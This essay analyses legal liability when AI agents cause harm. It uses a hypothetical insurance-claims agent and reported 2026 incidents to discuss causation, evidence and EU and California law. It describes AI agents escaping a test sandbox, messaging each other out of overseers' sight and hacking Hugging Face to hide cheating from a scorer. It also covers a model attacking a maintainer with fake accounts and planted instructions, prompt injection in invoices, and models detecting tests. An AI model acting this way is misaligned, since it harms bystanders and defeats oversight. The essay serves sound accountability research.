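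A would also struggle to call B's change an extraordinary event that ends A's liability. Transformer counts thousands of versions of advanced models on Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately removed, so any developer should expect this. Giving the model away doesn't help A much either. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares an exemption for open-source AI to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits, and points out that ordinary tort law doesn't excuse generous people who harm others.

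A's ability to pay is a weaker argument. It explains why victims want to sue A, and why they may get nothing if they can't, but it does not show that A did anything wrong.

Opponents of liability can point to the benefits of publishing model weights. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and small firms can compete without paying to train a model from scratch. Outsiders can also check developers' safety claims. Some of the research on emergent misalignment, including the experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, depended on published weights.

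A earns little from most of these benefits. A company that sells access can add the expected cost of lawsuits to its price, but A cannot charge people who download its model for free. A therefore has more reason to withhold a useful model for fear of lawsuits. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) mentions less open-source development as a possible drawback of making AI companies pay regardless of fault. This is a prediction, and some companies have commercial reasons to keep publishing their models. Moonshot, for example, also sells access to K3.1 Pro through its own servers.

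An exemption could protect volunteers without protecting commercial developers. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu (2026) would exempt AI that is both non-commercial and fully open-source. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Most leading open-weight models would not qualify as fully open, because their developers keep the training data private.

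Another objection is that one more open model adds little risk if criminals can already get similar help elsewhere, but this depends on which models it is compared with. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found it far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks but ahead of GLM-5.2, making it the strongest open-weight model on this measure (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Moonshot defends K3.1 Pro by saying that it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the developers of closed models can monitor and block attackers, so an open model with the same abilities is more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases in risk can add up. The total danger can therefore grow even if each release looks harmless when its developer compares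 it only with the latest rival.

*Responsibility follows control* objects that the debate treats publication as the only decision that matters. It argues that developers should answer for training and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. In the insurance case, this division would put much of the responsibility on C, which chose an unknown model and kept no backup. A would still bear some responsibility if it had published without reasonable testing.

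Negligence fits this division better than a rule that makes A pay for every harm involving its model. Ramakrishnan defends it, with qualifications, as the main basis for liability over such models because it is general and flexible. A court could ask what A knew at release, what tests of altered versions would have shown, and whether a slower or more limited release would have kept most of the benefits. Limited release is an option because openness is not "all or nothing" (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026). The court should also expect more care before release than it would from a company that can still correct its model afterwards. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. But a higher standard of care would not solve the problem of proving causation. If a neglected precaution would have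 stopped only one attack in ten, each victim could fail to prove that it would have stopped theirs, and the developer would pay nothing for any of the ten.

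## Who answers when an agent acts on its own?

Nobody at A, B or C told the insurance agent to delete the records. C gave it a task, such as clearing a backlog of claims, and the agent chose the steps. Each company can therefore argue that no person made the harmful decision. Philosophers were debating this argument long before insurers used AI agents.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do about them. An ordinary machine fits this principle because its manual describes what it will do. If the machine behaves as described, its operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, its maker is. A machine that keeps learning in use doesn't fit, because nobody can write a manual for behaviour it has yet to acquire. Matthias imagines a lift that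 learns a building's traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The operator didn't command this and the maker could not have predicted it, so Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust.

He concedes that the maker may still be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. He also denies that statistical knowledge closes the gap, because a maker may know that 97% of its lifts work almost perfectly without knowing what a particular lift will do. As an argument about law, this is the weakest step. No court would excuse a bottling company that knows one bottle in a thousand will burst just because it cannot say which one.

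Most of today's agents also differ from Matthias's machines because their weights stay fixed while they work, although the material they read and the notes they keep change. A can therefore test the same model that C will run, but not on everything it will encounter in C's use.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and asks who could be held responsible. The programmers could be if they were negligent, but not if they had warned the army of this risk, or if the machine's autonomy meant that they could neither control nor predict its choice. The commander accepted some risk, as with artillery that may miss, but blaming the commander becomes less fair the more freely the weapon selects its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares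 such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to be fully responsible. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because in a just war somebody must be able to answer for each death.

In the insurance case, A and B resemble the programmers, and C resembles the commander. But Sparrow treats the autonomous weapons of his time like other long-range weapons that may go astray. His argument concerns future machines that act for their own reasons, and it is far from obvious that a claims agent does so.

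### Carelessness, promises and answers

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, replies with the example of an engineer who builds a vehicle she can neither control nor predict, makes no effort to reduce the risks, and sends it out. It injures bystanders, and she is plainly to blame. A gap can therefore exist only where nobody was careless or malicious, which the first section called a fault gap. Königs finds that people who believe in the gap have not said which conduct would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous.

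This reply moves the dispute from what the machine chose to what people did beforehand, which courts are much better at judging. But Königs deliberately leaves out the problem of many hands by having one engineer do everything. His argument shows that carelessness at A, B or C would count, but not how to find out which of them was careless.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer in advance to take responsibility for whatever a military robot does. This answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since the person agreed to be held responsible. The commercial equivalent is a promise to pay for an agent's mistakes, and A has little reason to make one unless customers or the law require it.

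Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks AI produces too many responsible parties rather than too few. He starts from a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck, and the parents are entitled to an explanation from him. For Kiener, anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it in this sense, even if they took every care. On this view, A, B and C could all owe the policyholders an answer.

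Kiener separates that obligation to answer from paying compensation, and accepts that a driver may need to say little more than that he did his best. If A gave that answer, the policyholders would still not know what its tests had found.

### Can every act be traced to a human choice?

Hilbert, writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, denies that an agent's autonomy breaks the link between its actions and people. Every machine-learning system needs an objective, and a person specifies it. People also choose the training data, the setting in which the system runs, the instructions it receives and how closely anyone watches it afterwards. In the insurance case, A chose to reward completed tasks, B chose the claims files, C granted deletion rights, a claims handler typed "clear the backlog by Friday", and C decided nobody needed to check. Hilbert accepts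 that a machine able to replace all its inherited goals would break this link, but says none exists.

He explains unpredictability by comparing a model to a die. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every face knows what number it will roll. Someone who makes a fair die chooses only the odds, but is still responsible for that choice. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer did not choose a particular harmful output but did choose the process that made some outputs more likely than others, and can be responsible for dangers it knew or should have known about.

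*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that people's and agents' contributions become so entangled that nobody can reliably separate them, and that tort law should replace the search for causes with strict or no-fault schemes. Hilbert can avoid separating people's contributions from agents', because he assigns the machine's part to the people who shaped it. But he must then separate those people's contributions from one another, which is just as hard in the insurance case. Under strict liability, a legislature would still have to decide whether A, B or C is liable.

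Tracing a harm to someone's choice also doesn't show that the harm was foreseeable. Everything A's model does can be traced to A's choice of training objective, so if tracing were enough, all of it would have been foreseeable. Emergent misalignment is a counterexample, because its effects could be traced to the decision to fine-tune on insecure code but still surprised experts. Hilbert's own standard is that the choices must have made that category of harm a foreseeable risk. But he goes too far when he says that unexpected behaviour in pursuit of a goal "deepens" the responsibility of whoever set it. That depends on whether they should have expected the agent to use such means.

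Even a clean test result can leave a category of harm foreseeable. Suppose A gives its model 1,000 test tasks and it never deletes a file wrongly. If the true rate of wrongful deletion is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The test is therefore good evidence only against rates above that. If C handles 50,000 claims a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 150 wrongful deletions. Even a rate of one in 10,000, which the test would miss nine times out of ten, would mean about five. A cannot say which records are in danger, but it can foresee that some may be, and it would be overstating its evidence if it announced that the model never exceeds its limits. (All this assumes that the test tasks resemble C's work. If they don't, the test shows even less.)

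### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and run the agents, so it could not blame a separate fine-tuner or deployer. The main questions are what OpenAI should have foreseen and whether it took enough care.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that, to measure the most the models could do, it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and left off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, adds that the tests lacked other production protections, including the usual system prompts (standing instructions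 to the model) and an automatic review of the agents' actions. The company had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. It relied on an isolated environment that gave the agents no direct internet access.

The August account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
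|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service, which becomes an improvised message board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity crashes the service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing, and agents create a new board |
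| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity, traces the attack to its own agents and says so publicly |

OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

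The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini adds that they exchanged some 70,000 messages. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed a few accounts on other companies' services.

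OpenAI's first explanation of the attack was incomplete. In July it said the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. The outside investigators found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce an accepted answer to any task, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could hide their cheating from it. OpenAI later explained that its version of the scorer never ran the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

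Forlini points out that OpenAI has also not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Hilbert says the operator tasked a model "only with scoring well", but outsiders cannot check this. The wording matters because if an agent ignored a clear order to leave outside systems alone, that would point more to a problem in its training, whereas a vague order would point more to a mistake by the people who wrote it.

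### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

OpenAI has some good arguments that the attack was hard to foresee. It had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. Hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack another company to fool a scorer that was not checking. Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "possibly the first of its kind".

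The harm can also be described more broadly. OpenAI was asking models to break into software, with reduced safeguards, so it is not surprising that they might break into the wrong software. Staff had seen both the message board and the unauthorised internet access in May. OpenAI's investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round the limits of their environment. Better isolation and monitoring would have guarded against this whole category of harm, and nobody needed to foresee the agents' plan to see why both were useful.

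OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the outage in early July did not know about the message board. That would be an example of the problem of many hands within a single firm. Not knowing might help those leaders as individuals, but courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their company.

OpenAI has unusually good evidence about what its missing monitors would have done, because it could run them on the recorded transcripts. It reports that the system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so a court would want to know how the July version would have performed. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and in June staff received one and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI could argue that staff might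 have done the same again, but it would then be relying on one of its own failures to excuse another.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whatever the outcome, the next developer will find it harder to claim that it didn't foresee such an incident. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

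### When three companies shape the act

OpenAI could change any part of its own setup and see the effect. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary system prompt and surrounding software.

If another company had run the test on OpenAI's model, both companies could have cited this result in their defence. OpenAI could have said that the harm would have been a hundred times less likely with its normal setup. The other company could have replied that a model's setup should never be the only thing preventing it from carrying out a cyberattack, and that OpenAI's training had rewarded the behaviour.

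The insurance case has the same structure. A's training rewarded finished tasks, B's files presented deletion as routine, and C told the agent to clear the backlog by Friday. The agent may have deleted the records only because all three factors were present, in which case each is a but-for cause. An expert would need material from all three companies to find out. If the deletions stopped under a system prompt that A recommends, C would be at fault for not using it only if A had told customers that it mattered.

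Victims can sometimes prove carelessness without looking inside the model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior says that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. This works well when one company answers for the whole car. Missing records might similarly show that somebody was careless, but not whether it was A, B or C. The inference could still be important, because claimants would have to prove negligence if courts don't hold AI makers strictly liable. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, tells Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they consider AI socially useful.

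Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks tort law needs only limited changes to handle such cases. One proposal is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a bad batch of steel. American law generally holds manufacturers strictly liable for such defects, so the outsiders would not have to prove that B chose its files carelessly.

### What several agents add

C might divide the work among several agents from different suppliers. One reads each new claim, another marks duplicates and a third deletes the marked claims. If the second marks a genuine claim as a duplicate and the third deletes it, somebody has to work out where the failure began.

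AI models cannot yet reliably identify which agent or step caused a failure from the agents' logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues, introduced a benchmark called Who&When, built from failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best results were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Later in 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict*, by West and colleagues, reported step accuracy of about 47% on automatically generated systems and 29% on more complicated hand-built ones. Its method asks a model to imagine correcting a step and predict what would have followed, which is essentially the but-for test. Newer models may do better, but a court could hardly rely on a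 method that misidentifies the step more than half the time.

Even a perfect score would not settle who is liable, because the benchmark tests only for the earliest decisive error, and the law may also hold a later party responsible for failing to catch it. If the agent that deleted the file should have checked it first, its supplier cannot avoid liability by showing that the mistake began elsewhere.

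Agents can also change one another's behaviour. According to OpenAI, one of the four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the Hugging Face incident was agents adopting goals from one another.

Suppose that 40% of agents working beside one that cheats also cheat, compared with 2% of otherwise similar agents without a cheating neighbour. If an agent with a cheating neighbour cheats, the chance that it did so because of that neighbour is (40 − 2)/40, or 95%. The supplier of the first cheating agent is an obvious target for a lawsuit, but the supplier of the second also contributed by selling an agent that so readily copies cheating. If a developer tests its model alone and finds that it rarely cheats, that finding may be accurate but still mislead a customer who runs the model in a team. A developer that sells agents for teamwork therefore has good reason to test them in teams.

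In the Hugging Face transcripts, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though it had received permission. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. OpenAI had trained them all, so training alone cannot explain the difference, and an investigator would also need to know what each agent had read.

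### Instructions planted by an outsider

An agent may also obey people who have no right to instruct it. Suppose a dishonest garage owner hides in a repair invoice an instruction to approve the claim and delete the earlier damage assessment. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It works because the model receives C's instructions and the text of the invoice together and may treat both as orders, even though the hidden instruction has no more authority than the "GO" on the message board.

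The garage owner has committed fraud and should pay. If nobody can find him, or he has no money, the other victims will seek compensation from A, B and C. Hilbert suggests that as prompt injection becomes an established practice, responsibility could shift towards the user or an intermediary, although a company with inadequate safeguards would remain liable. That seems right for users who are harmed by tricking a chatbot, but it is less convincing where the victim is a bystander, because A, B and C can more easily foresee a well-known attack and will find it harder to argue that it was a superseding cause.

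Each could have taken precautions. A could train its model to ignore orders that appear inside documents, and B could test whether it does so with invoices, but neither can be sure of blocking every wording. C could require a person to approve every deletion, which does not depend on the model recognising the hidden order. C's failure to do this may therefore be easier to prove in a negligence case than a flaw in A's training. The invoice containing the hidden line would also be useful evidence, if the agent did not delete it.

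### What California's AB 316 changes

In lawsuits over harm from AI, a California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers A, B and C. OpenAI wrote that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", but in a California court that would not be a defence by itself.

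Under the law, the claimant must still prove every element of the claim, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. They can therefore make much of Matthias's argument in a different form. A cannot argue that the agent made its own decision, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to behave that way. The second argument is harder to make, because A can then be questioned about what it tested and knew.

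AB 316 probably bars few defenses that would have succeeded. Choi had already found the argument that a model is an intervening actor unpersuasive, and an AI system has no legal personality or money of its own. The law may matter more in front of a jury, because it stops a company's lawyers from inviting jurors to blame the machine, though jurors may still do so unprompted. It does not affect disputes between companies in the supply chain. In the insurance case, A could no longer blame the agent, but it could still blame B's files and C's missing backup.

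## Can anyone show afterwards whose contribution mattered?

When A, B and C blame one another, each accusation depends on what the agent would have done under other conditions. Engineers investigating a car crash might look for the part that broke. A language model usually has no broken part to find, but anyone with a copy can run it again.

### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could help to show |
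|---|---|---|
| A's original weights | A, or anyone if A published them | How the agent would have acted without B's training |
| B's fine-tuned weights | B, or A if A's servers ran the training | How the agent that C used behaves |
| Training records | A for the original training, B for the insurance files | Whether either company rewarded careless deletion or gave examples of it |
| System prompts | B and C | What limits the agent was working under |
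| Action logs | C, and A if the model ran on A's servers | What the agent read, wrote and did before the deletion |
| Test results | Whoever ran the tests | What each company knew |

Outsiders hold none of these records, which can be too large for them to search even if a court hands them over. Hilbert puts the attack on Hugging Face at roughly 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. Anthropic's first search for test runs that had reached the internet missed one incident, and the company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents already known and no others as severe. An outsider could not have done this, so the public has to rely on a search by the company whose models were under suspicion.

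### Rerunning the incident

The most direct test is to rebuild C's system as it was before the deletion and run the task many times, changing one company's contribution at a time. One run of each version would show little, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The expert has to compare how often the harm occurs. Suppose the agent destroys the records in these shares of runs:

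| | Sound base model | Flawed base model |
|---|---|---|
| Without B's fine-tuning | 1% | 3% |
| With B's fine-tuning | 2% | 12% |

Removing B's fine-tuning cuts the rate from 12% to 3%, which avoids 75% of the losses. Fixing A's model cuts it from 12% to 2%, which avoids 83%. The two figures add up to 158% because the flaws make each other worse. If their effects simply added up, the combined rate would be 4%, made up of 1 point that occurs anyway, 2 from A's flaw and 1 from B's. The other 8 points arise only when both flaws are present, so either fix removes them and they count in full towards both companies' percentages.

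The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, produces shares that do add up to the total. It averages what each flaw adds when the flaws are introduced one at a time, in every possible order. If A's flaw comes first, it adds 2 points and B's then adds 9. If B's comes first, it adds 1 point and A's then adds 10.

- A's average is (2 + 10)/2 = 6 points.
- B's average is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 points.

Together they account for the 11 points above the 1% that would have occurred anyway, and A's share is 6/11, or about 55%.

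This share depends on whose faults the expert includes. All four versions above lack a backup, which would have saved the records every time. If we treat C's missing backup as a third flaw, there are six possible orders, and averaging over them gives A about 31% of the 12 points, B 26% and C 43%. A's share falls from 55% to 31% although A did nothing differently. Each further party doubles the number of versions to test, so three parties require eight and ten would require 1,024.

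### What the percentages prove

American and English courts generally ask separately about each company whether its fault more likely than not caused the harm. At most 3 of every 12 losses would have happened without B's training, so the chance that the training was a but-for cause of this particular loss is at least 75%. It could be higher if B's training also prevented some losses that A's model alone would have caused. The chance for A's flaw is at least 83%. Both figures are above 50%, so each company counts as a cause of the whole loss.

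Now suppose the combined rate was only 4%, because the flaws did not make each other worse. Removing B's training would avoid 25% of losses, and fixing A's model would avoid exactly 50%. This kind of evidence is enough only if a flaw more than doubles the risk, so on these figures alone neither company's fault was more likely than not a cause. The outsiders therefore lose against both, although careful work by both companies would have prevented three-quarters of the losses.

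The standard of proof also varies between countries. Many European courts require a high degree of probability. If a judge took that to mean 90%, neither 75% nor 83% would be enough, and neither company would be liable on the experimental results that made both liable in London.

These percentages describe a whole class of runs, and evidence about the actual run can change them. If C's log shows that the agent applied a duplicate-spotting rule found only in B's files, the chance that B's training mattered is much higher than 75%.

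### A replay of a real incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. The model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. It also planted instructions to trick other people's AI coding assistants. Anthropic had trained the model, and UK AISI had set the task and deliberately allowed internet access. The model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

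In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI tried to find out what had made the difference. They took the record of the run, ending just before the model submitted the code, and condensed it into a summary, as agents routinely do during long tasks. They then edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the outside world's responses.

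To test whether better information would have stopped the attack, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. UK AISI's failure to make the maintainer's identity clear therefore seems to have mattered little, but an explicit ban would probably have prevented the attack.

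The researchers also put other models in the same situation. Most attacked at least sometimes, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so the attack depended partly on which model was running. It also depended on internet access, without which the model could hardly have reached the maintainer.

### Where a rerun can mislead

A replay that starts late in a run can miss part of the cause. Every model in the UK AISI replay started just before the attack, from a summary of Mythos 5's work. A more cautious model might never have got that far, so the replay tested only the last decision. Testing the whole run would mean replaying it from the beginning, which costs more and requires recreating far more of the original environment.

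The environment in which the agent acted may no longer exist. In the insurance case, an expert needs the claims files the agent was reading, but the agent deleted them. A may also have retired its model by then. A simulator can generate plausible files, but if an odd feature of C's system led the agent to delete the real ones, the generated files may not reproduce that feature.

The expert also needs a base model without the flaw for comparison, and A may never have trained one. The expert would then have to use a later version of A's model or a competitor's, and either will differ from the flawed model in many other ways.

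Randomness limits what a small number of runs can show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 original runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. An expert would need well over a hundred runs of each version to reliably distinguish a rate of 12% from one of 3%, as in the insurance example.

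The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were getting better at telling tests from real use. In December, UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs in one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

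Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it so often suspected a simulation. In a wider set of 100 invented hacking exercises, it concluded in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. Mythos 5 suits a replay better because its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. But when the researchers asked it about the purpose of the exercise, 45% of its answers identified the exercise as at least partly such a test. Newer Claude models attacked far less often in these exercises but were also much more aware of being tested, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better training.

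A model's reaction to signs of a test can bias a rerun against either side. Suppose the expert uses A's newest model as the sound one, and it leaves the files alone only because the rerun looks like a test. The rerun then exaggerates how much harm better training would have prevented, which is unfair to A. If the newest model instead deletes the files freely because they look fake, the error favours A.

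### Tracing behaviour to the training data

A rerun might show that B's training mattered without showing which files were responsible, and B may want to blame whoever supplied some of them. Training-data attribution methods estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. The most reliable method is to leave some examples out, retrain the model and compare the results.

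B could do this by dividing its 6,000 files into 60 batches and repeating the fine-tuning 60 times, leaving out a different batch each time. With the model sizes assumed earlier, this would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the number used in A's original training. But nobody is likely to repeat A's training even once for a lawsuit over claims files. The method can therefore produce much better evidence about the fine-tuner's contribution than about the developer's.

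Influence functions are a cheaper alternative that avoids retraining. They estimate how much the model's error on an output y would rise if the developer had left out a training example z:

change in error ≈ (1/n) g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. The lists g(y) and g(z) record how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on y and on z, and H describes how those effects change as the weights move. A large positive result means that learning z made y more likely. The formula assumes that training had settled at a low point of the error and that removing one example makes only a small difference. For a model with 70 billion weights, H would be a table with 70 billion rows and 70 billion columns, so software has to approximate it, which adds a second approximation to a formula that is already an estimate.

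Both methods are less reliable when examples act together. OpenAI's researchers found that bad examples could misalign a model when they made up a quarter of the data. If half of B's files are bad, removing any single batch leaves more than enough bad files to misalign the model, so the test could miss the contribution of every batch.

In the experiment with hidden German instructions, by contrast, the poisoned number lists had no effect until the researchers added harmless ones. The model then answered one user in German 72% of the time. If the harmless lists alone would also have had no effect, leaving out either group would have removed the effect, and the Shapley value would credit each with 36 percentage points. But whoever supplied the harmless lists had done nothing wrong. Because attribution measures influence, a court still has to decide who was careless.

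### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal activity represents. This could help a court decide whether an agent deleted a file because of a habit it learned from B or because of a general disregard for limits that came from A.

Anthropic already uses such methods to look for test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. In automated behavioural audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even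 in which direction. The same objection would apply in court, because an expert who finds a thought about duplicates next to a deletion still has to show that the deletion would not have happened without that thought.

Experimenters get stronger evidence when they change the internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes. One team did this by removing a model's persona directions during fine-tuning. Such an experiment can locate the mechanism, but the company at fault could be either the one that left it in the model or the one that activated it. The experiment also requires considerable skill and access to the weights, which A usually has and an injured policyholder does not. Hilbert, who is generally optimistic about tracing responsibility to people, lists proving fault inside an opaque model as one of four remaining gaps.

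An agent's written reasoning is easier to read but may be unreliable. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was an AI agent because the software project contained an instruction file for Claude, though a human who codes with Claude would have the same file. It also attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it separately, it answered that an attack would harm a real person. Asking the insurance agent why it deleted the records could therefore produce a confident but worthless answer. Järviniemi and colleagues say they had no clear way to verify the model's written reasoning, but could not have understood the incident without it.

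They also suspect that Anthropic's training favoured completing tasks over other considerations, but they lacked the training records to show this with much confidence. They work for a government institute and had Anthropic's cooperation and access to the unredacted transcripts. A private claimant would normally have less cooperation and access. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than UK AISI expected, so this kind of evidence may get worse.

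### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

When evidence is hard to obtain, the law can require less of it, as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does for some claims. The directive replaces a 1985 law and treats all software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products.

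The new directive would do little for the outsiders in the insurance case. It lets only natural persons claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that nobody uses for professional purposes. It excludes purely financial losses, so unpaid garages, clinics and policyholders would need another basis for their claims. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for firms that sell an agent under their own brand. It says they will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

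Suppose instead that the deleted records included approvals for medical treatment, and that a policyholder became seriously ill while waiting for hers. She can use the directive, and would start by asking for evidence. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court must order a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the material in an understandable form. These rules apply only to defendants, so if she sues B alone, her access to A's training records depends on national law. The directive also does not require a company to run new experiments for her.

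The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage. This can include a rule that it must keep logs.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume the causal link. A broader presumption applies if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. The European Parliament and Council mention machine learning as a source of such complexity, and say the claimant can show that proof is difficult without explaining how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these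 presumptions.

In the rerun example, 75% and 83% should both count as "likely", even in a country that normally demands near certainty. If the flaws had not made each other worse, A's 50% would be doubtful and B's 25% almost certainly would not count as likely. The presumption therefore helps a claimant whose evidence is good but incomplete, but it helps little when a flaw adds only slightly to the risk.

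The policyholder may not have to find out whether A or B caused the defect. As the manufacturer of the finished product, B is liable for its defects, including those in components B built into it. To recover from A as well, she must show that A's model was defective and made B's product defective. A can defend itself by proving that B's design or instructions caused the defect. If both are liable, she can collect the whole amount from either. C's missing backup would not reduce what they owe her.

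### Modified and open models under the directive

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. This test does not depend on computing power, so B's 6,000 files could be enough.

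A does not escape liability just because B modified the model. If A authorised or consented to the change, the directive treats it as within A's control, and A cannot argue in its defence that the defect arose after it supplied the model. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service will find it hard to deny that it authorised fine-tuning. It is less clear whether a licence that lets anyone modify published weights counts as consent. The European Parliament and Council say that merely making it technically possible to connect other components is not consent to connecting them, but a licence gives express permission.

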